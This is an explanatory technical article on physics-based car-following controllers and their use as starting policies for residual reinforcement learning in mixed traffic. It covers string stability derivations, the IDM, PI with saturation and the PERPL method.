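# Physics-based expert controllers as a starting point for reinforcement learning in automated driving among human drivers

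## Mixed traffic, reinforcement learning and the meanings of stability

In mixed traffic, automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. An automated vehicle needs a controller, a rule that turns sensor readings into acceleration. The two main ways to get one are to write it by hand, from vehicle physics or a theory of traffic flow, and to have a computer find it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Some designs combine the two by starting from a hand-built controller and using reinforcement learning to correct or tune it.

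Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that automated vehicles now operate on public roads. Popular simulators, however, still represent the human drivers around them with replayed recordings or simple formulas. The usual formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which computes a driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Rahmani and colleagues judge that such formulas capture aggregate traffic patterns but poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary. Results from simulated mixed traffic share this weakness.

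### Car-following and stop-and-go waves

Car-following means staying in lane behind another vehicle and controlling only one's own speed. In most models the follower's acceleration depends on three quantities: the gap, the follower's speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead. The desired gap usually grows with speed:

desired gap = d₀ + h·v

Here d₀ is the distance at standstill, v is the follower's speed and h is the time gap, which is the number of seconds the follower needs at its present speed to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. The ISO standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC), the driver-assistance system that holds a car at a set gap, recommends a time gap of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Human drivers keep a gap of one to two seconds, according to the review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025).

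Human drivers can cause a traffic jam just by following one another. Suppose a line of cars is moving at 20 m/s and one driver slows to 18. The driver behind notices a second late, when the gap is already too short, and has to drive slower than 18 m/s for a while to restore it. The third driver therefore faces a larger drop in speed and reacts just as late, so the slowdown grows from car to car until someone stops. This is a stop-and-go wave, and it can form without an accident, lane closure or slip road. 22 drivers who started evenly spaced on a 230-metre ring produced one. On motorways, these waves travel against the traffic at 15 ± 5 km/h, according to an earlier literature survey cited in *Linearized Theory of Traffic Flow* (2014).

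The classical explanation for stop-and-go waves is delay and inertia. In *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics*, Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues (2025) showed in simulation that random error in gap measurements can also cause them. They added this error to a car-following model that is stable at every parameter setting according to linear theory. Small disturbances still died out, but once the error was large enough, the traffic formed a wave that then sustained itself. Linear theory covers only small disturbances, so a stability proof based on it does not rule out stop-and-go waves.

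### Reinforcement learning on one car-following task

*Physics Enhanced Residual Policy Learning (PERPL) for safety cruising in mixed traffic* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical learning task. The follower is a connected automated vehicle (CAV), an automated vehicle that also receives data by radio from other vehicles. Ten times a second it reads its **state**, which consists of the gap error (actual gap minus desired gap), the speed difference (the leader's speed minus its own) and its own acceleration. With d₀ at 4 metres and h at 2 seconds, the desired gap for a car doing 15 m/s is 34 metres. If that car is 27 metres behind a leader doing 10 m/s, its gap error is −7 m and its speed difference is −5 m/s.

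The **action** is one number, the acceleration to apply next. The **policy** is the mapping from states to actions, which control engineers call a control law. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (Di and Shi, 2020) lists this pair in a table of equivalent terms from the two fields. A policy can be a written formula or a neural network, so a hand-built controller can serve as a starting policy.

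After each step the learner receives a reward, which is a score for that step. In *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, Yi, Xu and Wang (2026) define the reward as a weighted sum of three terms, each between −1 and 0. The safety term falls when the time to collision (the seconds until impact if both vehicles hold their speeds) drops below a threshold. The comfort term penalises abrupt changes of acceleration, and the efficiency term is highest at a time gap of 1.26 seconds.

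The learner's aim is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The **value** of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the learner can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its present policy. Long and colleagues set γ to 0.9. At ten decisions a second, this gives a rather short horizon, since a penalty one second away keeps 35 per cent of its weight and one three seconds away keeps about 4 per cent. Stop-and-go waves take longer than that to build, and they harm vehicles further back. None of the three reward terms above measures that harm.

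Training repeats a loop in which the policy network, called the actor, produces a probability distribution over accelerations, the simulator draws one and applies it, and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, provides the expectation by estimating value.

Four algorithms recur in this literature. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) explicitly limits how far each update may move the policy. Its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive for an update to move the policy far from the previous one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds noise to the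 actions used to compute its training targets.

### Why a random start is awkward on the road

In unconstrained reinforcement learning, the starting policy is a network with random weights, so its first accelerations are arbitrary. The TD3 car-following design in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) allows accelerations from −5 to +5 m/s². An untrained network that outputs +5 closes a 37-metre gap to a steadily moving leader in under four seconds. Such exploration is unacceptable on a real road. In a simulator it wastes only computing time, but much of the early data then describes crashes instead of the ordinary following the car will mostly do.

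The same design includes safety in the reward, which is the sum of an efficiency term, an acceleration term and a collision term. Long and colleagues object that this turns a hard limit into a penalty, and that nobody can expect a policy to respect the limit before training has converged. Convergence does not fully solve the problem, because a large enough gain on the other terms can still outweigh a small increase in risk. The weights the designer chose determine how large that gain must be.

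A converged policy can also fail in traffic unlike its training data. Long and colleagues trained a plain PPO follower on recorded motorway trajectories in which the leader's acceleration stayed within ±3 m/s². On fresh recordings of the same kind, its typical time-gap error rose only from 0.169 to 0.172 seconds. On trajectories with harsher braking and acceleration, the error was 2.43 seconds, and a safety filter (a final check that changes an action when it would break a safety condition) was active 7.92 per cent of the time. In one of these runs, the leader braked at 2.7 m/s², which was within the training limits, but the follower braked at only about 1.7 m/s². The gap shrank for some forty seconds until the time gap fell below one second, when the filter imposed braking of 12.1 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The harsh trajectories were artificial and deliberately extreme,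 so the 7.92 per cent figure does not estimate how often the filter would be active on a road, but the results do show that the low error on familiar data gave little warning of these failures.

Hand-built controllers also have weaknesses. Di and Shi criticise them for reducing driving to a few parameters under strong assumptions, and note that engineers have to redesign them for each new manoeuvre. But developing one doesn't require crashing a car, and engineers can examine how its formula behaves in conditions outside the data used to tune it.

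### Four properties behind two words

Researchers who study combined controllers, in which a hand-built controller and a learned part act together, draw on control theory and machine learning. Both fields use the word "stability", and "safety" is about as ambiguous. Between them, the two words refer to at least four different properties.

**Training stability** is a property of the learning process rather than of the car. Learning is stable if performance improves steadily, without collapses, and differs little between repeated runs. The performance of Long and colleagues' plain PPO learner deteriorated markedly when they switched to new leader trajectories after 3,000 rounds of training.

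**Local stability** means that a single follower behind a leader at constant speed returns to its desired gap and speed after a disturbance. According to the review by Korbmacher and colleagues, when disturbances are small and there is no delay, this requires only that the follower's acceleration increase with the gap and decrease with its own speed. Most sensible controllers meet this requirement.

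A line of vehicles has **string stability** if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. The size of the disturbance at each follower, divided by its size at the vehicle directly ahead, must therefore be at most 1. Researchers measure this ratio in two ways.

In the frequency form, the leader's speed oscillates gently at a single frequency. A linear follower settles into an oscillation of the same frequency, and the ratio of the two amplitudes is the gain at that frequency. The follower is string stable if its largest gain over all frequencies is at most 1:

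max |Γ(iω)| ≤ 1 over all frequencies ω

where Γ, the transfer function, relates the follower's speed oscillation to the leader's. Computing Γ takes an explicit formula for the controller, and a neural network does not readily supply one.

The time form needs only a recording. It compares accelerations over a whole drive, and the result is the damping ratio:

d = √( Σ aᵢ² / Σ aᵢ₋₁² )

where aᵢ is the follower's acceleration at each moment and aᵢ₋₁ that of the vehicle ahead. A value below 1 means that the follower smoothed the drive. Published figures call for some care, because Long and colleagues divide by the acceleration of the first vehicle in the whole line. A car that amplifies by 1.2 behind one that halves the disturbance then scores 0.6 and looks excellent. Yi and colleagues raise a different objection: the verdict can change with the length of the observation.

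The damping ratio also depends on which oscillations the drive contained. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted models to the cruise control of a 2015 electric car. The models were string unstable, yet simulated lines of cars of moderate length still damped some disturbances. A low damping ratio is therefore evidence about the particular drives measured. The frequency form covers every small oscillation, but only for the linear model of the car.

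**Collision avoidance** is the simplest of the four: the gap to the vehicle ahead never closes to zero. It always depends on assumptions about the starting situation and the brakes. The closest form of string stability is L∞, a stricter version that bounds the largest overshoot. The more common version, L2, bounds the energy of the disturbance, which both forms above measure. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) distinguishes the two versions and links L∞ directly to collisions.

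### One property without another

Even a simple controller can have one of these properties without another. Suppose the acceleration is the gap error times a gain kₚ, plus the speed difference times a gain kᵥ. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) gives conditions for this controller in an idealised car with no delay and no limit on braking. Local stability holds for any positive gains. L2 string stability holds exactly when h²kₚ + 2hkᵥ ≥ 2, where h is the time headway. The proof that vehicles never collide requires, among other things, hkᵥ ≥ 1 and a large enough starting gap for the speed.

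Let h = 1, kₚ = 0.5 and kᵥ = 0.2. The car is locally stable, so it settles behind a leader driving at constant speed. However, the string condition requires a value of at least 2, and these settings give only 0.9. The car amplifies every oscillation slower than about one cycle in 8.5 seconds, with a peak gain of 1.19 at a period of about 12 seconds. At that period, seven such cars in a row turn a 1 m/s oscillation into one of 3.3 m/s. A test that used only quick disturbances would give a damping ratio below 1 and would not reveal this amplification.

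Theodosis and colleagues give an example with kₚ = 2 and kᵥ = 0.1. The string condition comes to 2.2, so the car is L2 string stable, but hkᵥ is only 0.1, so the no-collision proof does not apply. The car may still avoid a crash, because the proof's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. But if the leader stops instantly from 20 m/s, the follower in the model comes about a metre closer than its standstill distance, even though the model lets it brake harder than real tyres could. Whether the cars collide then depends on how large the standstill distance is.

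In this idealised model, gains that satisfy the no-collision condition are also string stable, but relying on this for real vehicles would be a mistake. If a car cuts in five metres ahead while moving 10 m/s slower, the follower must brake at 10 m/s² to avoid it, whatever its gains. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) does not treat string stability as a guarantee against collisions and imposes separate limits on the gap.

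Production cars can also hold a steady gap without being string stable. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from 2018 and judged every one string unstable. In their platoon test, seven identical cars were following steadily at 50 mph when the lead vehicle slowed to 44 mph. The 6 mph dip grew to 25 mph by the last car, an average increase of about 23 per cent per vehicle. That car fell below its cruise control's minimum speed, and its driver had to take over. There was no crash, but the line as a whole behaved much like the human drivers on the ring.

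Training stability is also separate from the other kinds of stability. A learner can improve smoothly in every run towards a policy that amplifies traffic waves if its reward doesn't measure them.

A claim that a hand-built starting controller makes reinforcement learning "more stable" could therefore refer to any of the four properties, so it needs to specify which one improves and how. Starting with sensible driving might make training steadier without affecting the finished policy. String stability is harder to improve, because the hand-built formula would have to keep shaping the car's acceleration after the learned part has contributed.

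## The hand-built controllers and what they assume

Sheng, Huang and Chen (2024), in *Traffic expertise meets residual RL*, allow any conventional controller as the starting policy, whether a set of hand-written rules, a physics formula or an optimiser. For car-following, the candidates include linear feedback on the gap error and the speed difference, the IDM, a wave-damping rule known as PI with saturation, and model predictive control. Each rests on assumptions about sensors, brakes and the surrounding traffic, which a learner that starts from it inherits.

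### Linear feedback with a constant time gap

The prior that Long and colleagues use is the simplest of these:

u = K_d·(s − d₀ − h·v) + K_v·(v_L − v)

Here u is the commanded acceleration, s the gap, v the car's own speed and v_L the leader's speed. The first bracket is the gap error and the second is the speed difference. Calibration on recorded motorway trajectories gave K_d = 0.62 and K_v = 0.37, so every missing metre of gap adds 0.62 m/s² of braking, and every metre per second of closing speed adds 0.37 m/s².

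Without the standstill distance d₀, the desired gap of a stopped car is zero. Gunter and colleagues point out, in their study of the 2015 electric car, that such a rule makes the follower hit the car ahead as the line of cars stops. The value of d₀ does not affect string stability.

The time gap h affects string stability. Early designs tried to hold a fixed distance at every speed. According to *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018), no linear controller that acts only on the error in a fixed distance can be string stable, unless it relies on an exact mathematical cancellation. A desired gap that grows with speed adds the car's own speed to the formula, where it acts much like friction.

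The rule also assumes that a leader is always close by. Its output has no limit, so a gap error of 70 metres produces a commanded acceleration of 43 m/s². In practice, a car switches to ordinary cruise control when the road ahead is clear. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, model this as a weighted average of the two modes, with the weight on cruise control rising smoothly as the gap grows. They simulated nine followers behind a leader whose recorded speed varied between about 21 and 24.5 m/s. With the following rule alone, fitted to a commercial car, the range had grown to 17–28 m/s by the end of the line. With cruise control alone, which ignores the gap, the first follower hit the leader after 40.9 seconds. The blend kept speeds between about 21 and 25 m/s. The switching rule can therefore determine whether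 a line of cars damps a wave, but an analysis of the following formula alone leaves it out.

### When the linear controller damps a wave

The string-stability condition that Theodosis and colleagues give for this rule follows from the formula in a few steps. Suppose first that the car applies the commanded acceleration at once, so that u = v′. The gap changes at the rate v_L − v, so differentiating the formula gives

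v″ = K_d·(v_L − v − h·v′) + K_v·(v_L′ − v′)

When the leader's speed oscillates at frequency ω, each differentiation amounts to multiplication by iω. With V and V_L for the amplitudes of the follower's and the leader's speed, the equation becomes

V·[K_d − ω² + iω·(K_v + h·K_d)] = V_L·[K_d + iω·K_v]

The transfer function Γ is the ratio V/V_L:

Γ = (K_d + iω·K_v) / (K_d − ω² + iω·(K_v + h·K_d))

Its size is at most 1 when the denominator is at least as large as the numerator. In squares:

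(K_d − ω²)² + ω²·(K_v + h·K_d)² ≥ K_d² + ω²·K_v²

After multiplying out, K_d² and ω²·K_v² appear on both sides and cancel. Dividing what remains by ω² leaves

ω² + K_d·(K_d·h² + 2·K_v·h − 2) ≥ 0

Fast oscillations satisfy this easily, because ω² is large. Slow ones decide the matter. As ω approaches zero only the second term remains, so string stability requires

K_d·h² + 2·K_v·h ≥ 2

Shang and Wang give the same condition with both sides divided by two. The condition also explains two other results. If h is zero, the left side is zero whatever the gains, so a fixed distance cannot satisfy it. If K_v = 1/h, the second term alone equals 2, which is why Theodosis and colleagues need only a positive gap gain.

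Yi and colleagues add a third gain, K_a, on the leader's acceleration, which relaxes the low-frequency condition by adding 2·K_a to its left side. Their low-frequency condition is correct, but their other formulas are worth rederiving before reuse. The printed transfer function has the actuator lag where the derivation gives the time gap, and a condition for faster oscillations seems to have K_d and K_v swapped.

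With the gains of Long and colleagues and their time gap of 2 seconds, the sum is 0.62·4 + 2·0.37·2 = 3.96, which is well within the stable range. At 1 second the same gains give 0.62 + 0.74 = 1.36, and the car amplifies slow waves. The stability limit is 1.30 seconds. A longer time gap therefore improves stability but reduces the number of vehicles a lane can carry. For cars 4 metres long with a standstill distance of 4 metres, one lane at 25 m/s carries about 2,700 vehicles an hour at a time gap of 1 second and about 1,550 at 2 seconds.

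Higher gains can also meet the condition. With a time gap of 1 second, raising K_v from 0.37 to 0.69 is enough. Commercial cars seem to use much lower gains. For the seven 2018 models that Gunter and colleagues tested, the fitted gap gains ranged from 0.012 to 0.071, the speed gains from 0.110 to 0.338 and the time gaps from 0.544 to 2.054 seconds. Even a hypothetical car with the largest value of all three would reach only 1.69, which is too low to meet the condition.

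### Lag and delay

Real engines and brakes take time to respond. The usual model is a first-order lag, τ·a′ + a = u, in which the actual acceleration a approaches the command with time constant τ. Repeating the derivation gives

τ²·ω⁴ + [1 − 2τ·(K_v + h·K_d)]·ω² + K_d·(K_d·h² + 2·K_v·h − 2) ≥ 0

The condition for very slow waves is unchanged, but the middle term can now turn negative, and strong gains make that more likely. Long and colleagues assume a lag of 0.2 seconds. At their time gap of 2 seconds, all three terms stay positive, so the controller remains string stable at every frequency. At 1 second, the controller already amplifies some oscillations without the lag, and the lag raises the peak gain from 1.05 to 1.08, at a period of about 11 seconds. Over ten such vehicles, a 1 m/s oscillation at that period grows to 2.2 m/s.

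The inequality also sets a minimum time gap, because no pair of positive gains satisfies it if h is less than 2τ. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, the minimum is 0.4 seconds, well below any gap passengers would find comfortable. But Gunter and colleagues fitted lags of 0.153 to 0.994 seconds to commercial cars, which they attribute to the sensors and their noise filtering. An actuator lag of nearly one second would raise the minimum to about two seconds. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) derives a similar minimum for connected vehicles that receive data from several vehicles ahead.

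Radio delay is less harmful, at least as Long and colleagues model it. Their 0.3-second delay applies only to the leader's position and speed, so the follower responds 0.3 seconds later but no more strongly, and the size of Γ does not change. The delay does lengthen the gap, because the follower measures its distance to a point the leader has already left. At a steady 15 m/s, the follower ends up 4.5 metres further back than the formula specifies.

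All of this concerns small disturbances in a line of cars that is already moving steadily. In *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kerner (2020) deliberately made all the simulated cruise-control cars string-stable and found that they could still set off congestion at a bottleneck.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM began as a description of human drivers. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce jams recorded on German motorways. With the simplifications now standard, it reads

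acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b)))

The inputs are the same three as before, but Δv is now the closing speed, the car's own speed minus the leader's, so its sign is reversed from the linear rule. The parameters are the driver's desired speed v₀, the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable deceleration b, the time gap T and the standstill distance s₀. The exponent δ, usually 4, determines how early the acceleration decreases as the car nears v₀. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car approaches its desired speed. In traffic, the car brakes when the desired gap s* becomes large relative to the actual gap s.

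The model gets its name from the term with Δv. A car approaching a stationary obstacle must brake at v²/(2s) to stop in time at constant deceleration. If the ordinary following distance is ignored, the IDM brakes at the square of that figure divided by b. Suppose b is 3.9 m/s² and the car is doing 20 m/s. At 100 metres it needs 2 m/s², but the model brakes at only about 1. At 40 metres it needs 5, and the model brakes at 6.4. In both cases the deceleration then moves towards the comfortable value b, rising in the first because the car has braked less than it needed to and falling in the second because it has braked more.

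According to *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), this strategy makes the model collision-free as long as the car can physically brake as hard as the model requires. For the same reason, the paper says, the model is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. In reinforcement learning, the IDM often controls the simulated human drivers as well, so a learner trained among them will rarely meet a driver who looks away and runs into the car in front.

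The basic Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) leaves out reaction time, randomness and all vehicles beyond the one directly ahead. Sheng and colleagues object that its drivers are all identical and that its time gap and comfortable deceleration are fixed, since real people adjust both to circumstances. They keep the IDM as the core of their virtual training environment but add a neural network that learns the difference between the IDM's predictions and the observed traffic.

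Whether an IDM car damps waves depends on its speed, because the formula is nonlinear. The test is the one for the linear rule, with slopes in place of gains. Let p be the increase in acceleration per metre of extra gap, q the increase per metre per second of speed difference, and r the decrease per metre per second of own speed. String stability for small disturbances requires

p ≤ q·r + ½·r²

For the linear rule, p = K_d, q = K_v and r = h·K_d, and substituting these values gives the earlier condition. Long and colleagues chose IDM parameters for their simulated humans to reproduce string instability, with v₀ = 20.3 m/s, T = 1.2 s, a = 1.9 m/s², b = 3.9 m/s² and s₀ = 2 m. At 5 m/s the left side of the general condition is 0.47 and the right side is 0.41, so these drivers amplify waves. At 15 m/s the two sides are 0.11 and 0.16, so the drivers damp waves, with the change at about 12 m/s.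 An IDM with parameters fitted to people may therefore be a good model of the surrounding traffic but a poor prior for a car meant to damp its waves.

### PI with saturation

The linear rule and the IDM respond to the leader from moment to moment. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, instead designed a controller that tries to drive at the average speed of the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, the automated car lets a gap open when the leader pulls away and close when the leader brakes, so its own speed hardly changes. The controller is called "PI with saturation". PI stands for proportional-integral, a standard type of controller that responds to both the present error and the accumulated past error. Saturation refers to the limits that take over at short and long gaps.

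The controller first estimates the average speed U as the mean of the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds. It then sets a target speed:

v_target = U + v_catch·clip[(s − g_l)/(g_u − g_l)]

where clip limits a number to the range from 0 to 1. With the published values (v_catch = 1 m/s, g_l = 7 m, g_u = 30 m), the target equals the average speed at gaps up to 7 metres and rises to 1 m/s above it at 30 metres. This lets the car catch up slowly if it has fallen behind.

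At each time step the controller then updates the speed it commands:

new v_cmd = β·[α·v_target + (1 − α)·v_L] + (1 − β)·old v_cmd

α = clip[(s − s_safe)/(2 m)], β = 1 − α/2

The weight α sets the balance between the leader's speed and the target speed. It is 0 when the gap is at or below the safety distance s_safe, so only the leader's speed counts, and 1 when the gap exceeds s_safe by at least two metres, so only the target counts. The weight β sets how fast the commanded speed changes. The command moves halfway to the target in each step when α is 1, but jumps straight to the leader's speed when α is 0. A separate low-level controller turns the commanded speed into throttle and brake, and takes about 0.8 seconds to carry out most of a 1 m/s reduction.

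The safety distance is 4 metres or the speed difference multiplied by two seconds, whichever is larger. The printed formula subtracts the car's speed from the leader's, so the safety distance would grow when the leader pulls away and stay at 4 metres when the car is closing in. Stern and colleagues presumably meant the closing speed.

Several of these numbers are specific to the test track, a single-lane ring 260 metres round with 22 cars. The 38 seconds are roughly the time for one lap, and an open motorway has no such period. Nobody on the ring could cut into a gap of 30 metres. The formula also contains no time gap, so behind a leader at constant speed, the catch-up term closes the gap to about 7 metres or less, whatever the speed. That is one second at 7 m/s, a typical speed on the ring, but less than half a second at 15 m/s. The thresholds would need to change for faster traffic. Sheng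 and colleagues still had good reason to choose this controller as their initial policy, since their learner's task was also to smooth stop-and-go waves.

FollowerStopper, the other automatic controller in those experiments, drives at a desired speed set from outside until the gap to the car ahead becomes too short. This threshold increases with the closing speed. The car begins to slow at 6 metres if it is not closing in, at 15 metres if it is closing at 3 m/s and at 31 metres at 5 m/s.

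### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses the acceleration by optimization instead of a fixed formula. At every step, the controller uses a model of the traffic to predict the next few seconds and searches for the sequence of accelerations that minimizes an objective, which might combine gap error, fuel use and discomfort. It applies the first acceleration in the sequence, discards the rest and starts again with new measurements. The main advantage of MPC is that the search can include limits on speed, braking and gap directly as constraints.

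The search takes computing time, and Long and colleagues note that it often requires the engineer to state the problem in convex form, which guarantees that any local optimum is global. A neural network trained to imitate the solutions is much faster, but they argue that it can't outperform the MPC it copies. Sheng and colleagues stress that MPC depends on its prediction model and on the weights in its cost function. If the model assumes that the leader will hold its speed, for example, the plan may be poor when the leader brakes or accelerates.

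### The same situation under three controllers

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 15 m/s, 27 metres behind a leader doing 10 m/s. Long and colleagues leave out the standstill distance in this case, so a time gap of 2 seconds makes the desired gap 30 metres. The linear rule commands an acceleration of 0.62·(−3) + 0.37·(−5) = −3.7 m/s². Including the 4-metre standstill distance would increase the braking to 6.2 m/s². For the IDM with the parameters above, the desired gap s* is 2 + 18 + 13.8 = 33.8 metres, and the car brakes at 1.6 m/s². Braking at only 0.46 m/s² would be enough to match the leader's speed just before touching it, so both controllers are cautious by that measure.

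PI with saturation does not brake if the car has averaged 15 m/s over the last 38 seconds. The gap is much larger than the safety distance, so the commanded speed rises to 15.9 m/s. If the average had been 10 m/s, the commanded speed would fall to 10.9 m/s.

The table adds three variations. The linear rule again has a desired gap of 30 metres. PI with saturation has an average speed of 15 m/s and uses the closing speed in its safety distance.

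| Own speed, leader's speed, gap | Linear rule | IDM | PI with saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 10 m/s, 27 m | −3.7 m/s² | −1.6 m/s² | towards 15.9 m/s |
| 15 m/s, 15 m/s, 27 m | −1.9 m/s² | +0.3 m/s² | towards 15.9 m/s |
| 15 m/s, 15 m/s, 100 m | +43 m/s² | +1.3 m/s² | towards 16 m/s |
| 15 m/s, 10 m/s, 10 m | −14 m/s² | −20 m/s² | 10 m/s at once |

The second row explains most of the difference in the first. At a steady 15 m/s the IDM settles at a gap of about 24 metres, so 27 metres is about 3 metres more than it needs but 3 metres less than the linear rule needs. Setting T to 2 seconds and s₀ to zero in the IDM raises its braking in the original situation from 1.6 to 3.7 m/s², the same as the linear rule. In this case the choice of time gap matters more than the choice of formula. The formulas themselves differ at long gaps, where the linear rule gives an impossible acceleration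 and the IDM stays below its maximum. At 10 metres both give more braking than tyres can deliver, so any real version needs a limit on its output.

A learner's early experience depends on the controller it starts from. The linear rule with a 2-second gap produces long gaps and firm braking, while the IDM as parameterised here produces shorter gaps and gentler corrections. A learner that starts from PI with saturation has to learn to brake early on its own.

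## Adding a learned correction to a fixed controller

The simplest way to build on a hand-built controller is to leave it unchanged and add a learned term to its output. At each step the controller computes one acceleration, a neural network computes another, and the car applies the sum:

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

Here, s is the state, π is the hand-built controller, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. Training changes only θ. f_θ is called the residual policy, and the method is called residual policy learning.

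### Origins in robotics

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces this approach to feedback error learning, a scheme from 1988. Two groups working on robot arms independently published its present form in late 2018.

In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested the method on six simulated tasks, starting from controllers with known faults. In one task, a controller tuned to push a block across a table had to push another block with less than a fifth of the friction, and often shoved it off the edge. The controller alone succeeded about 45 per cent of the time, and adding a learned correction raised this to nearly 100 per cent. In another task, the robot had to drag a block with a hook while noise corrupted its position readings. The controller alone succeeded about 15 per cent of the time and learning from scratch almost never did,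 but the controller with a learned correction succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, trained a real robot arm to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-built controller succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, both alone and with the learned correction. When the blocks were randomly tilted, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the correction, after about three hours of training. By design, conventional control moved the gripper, which it does well, and the network handled contact and friction, which are hard to model. The network also received the positions of the standing blocks, which the controller ignored.

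A car-following rule also leaves out useful information. Nozari, Kamal and colleagues add a learned correction to constant-time-gap control so that connected vehicles can respond to aggregate traffic data as well as to the vehicle directly ahead.

### What the network learns from

Silver and colleagues treat the hand-built controller π as part of the environment in which the network learns. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the network learns in an environment where that probability is T(s, π(s) + a, s′). Any standard algorithm for continuous actions can then train the network.

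In the earlier example of a car 27 metres behind a slower leader, the linear rule commands −3.7 m/s². Suppose the network's average output in this state is zero and PPO samples a correction of −0.5 m/s² from the distribution around it. The car then brakes at 4.2 m/s². If the rewards that follow exceed the critic's estimate, PPO makes this correction more likely in similar states. If they fall short, PPO makes it less likely.

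The −3.7 does not depend on the network's weights, so it drops out when the algorithm differentiates the sum:

∇_θ π_θ(s) = ∇_θ f_θ(s)

The hand-built controller need not be differentiable, so it can be a list of if-then rules, an MPC search or a formula with abrupt limits, such as PI control with saturation. It still affects what the network learns, because it largely determines which states the car visits early in training and which accelerations the critic evaluates.

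This gradient does not keep the correction small. If the reward favours it, the network can learn to output +3.7 wherever the controller outputs −3.7 and cancel it completely. Silver and colleagues accept this and describe a spectrum from a nearly perfect controller, which needs only small corrections, to a poor one whose outputs are merely "hints" for exploration. The size of the correction matters for a car because a stability proof for the hand-built formula does not cover whatever the network adds to it.

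### Starting from zero

A network with random weights would add arbitrary accelerations to the controller's sensible ones. Silver and colleagues therefore initialize the weights of its last layer to zero, so that its output starts at zero in every state. The network can still learn, because the first update makes those weights nonzero and the gradient can then reach the earlier layers.

At the start of training, the car then drives like the hand-built controller on average, with random variation added because the algorithm needs it to explore. The designer has to keep this variation small if the early driving is to remain sensible.

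The critic can also make a good policy worse, because it starts with random weights and its early estimates are useless. Silver and colleagues therefore train the critic alone until its error falls below a threshold, and only then let the policy change. Success rates in their experiments still dipped early in training, then recovered and passed the hand-built controller's. A stricter threshold reduced the dip and had little effect on the time to convergence.

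### Limiting the correction

To keep the network from overriding the hand-built controller, a designer can cap the network's output at ±ε. With a cap of 1 m/s², the car in the example would brake at 2.7 to 4.7 m/s², whatever the network had learned. *PeRP* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses such a cap in a simulated system that advises a human driver what speed to hold. A fixed policy gives the general advice, and a bounded correction adapts it to drivers who habitually go faster or slower than advised.

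The cap also limits how much of the controller's error the network can correct. In the simulations of Long and colleagues, the radio delay causes the linear rule to keep the car 4.5 metres too far back at 15 m/s. To remove this error, the network has to add a steady 2.8 m/s² to offset the rule's braking. If the cap is 1 m/s², about 2.9 of the 4.5 metres remain.

*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for scaled racing cars. A large weight on the correction can destabilise early training, when the correction is still random. A small weight helps at first but later stops the learner from overriding the controller where it should.

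A penalty on large corrections can replace a fixed cap. *VITAL* (2026), a driving planner that corrects a learned base plan rather than a hand-built one, uses both a cap and a penalty. The penalty is ten times stronger in scenes where the base plan already scores well.

Where the limit is applied also matters. Many learning algorithms keep actions between −1 and 1 by passing them through tanh. Applying tanh to the sum of the hand-built action and the correction changes a hand-built action of 0.8 to 0.66 even when the correction is zero, so training no longer starts at the hand-built behaviour. Trumpp and colleagues avoid this by drawing actions from a bell curve that is cut off at the limits and peaks at the hand-built action when the correction is zero.

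### PERPL behind a single leader

PERPL, the car-following method of Long and colleagues, adds a PPO network to their linear rule. A safety barrier then checks the sum:

acceleration = barrier(linear output + network output)

The barrier is a safety filter. It limits the acceleration to values that keep the time gap at the next step between 1 and 3 seconds, and selects the value closest to the sum. The formula does not separately cap the network's output. The simulated car has the same 0.2-second actuator lag and 0.3-second radio delay as before.

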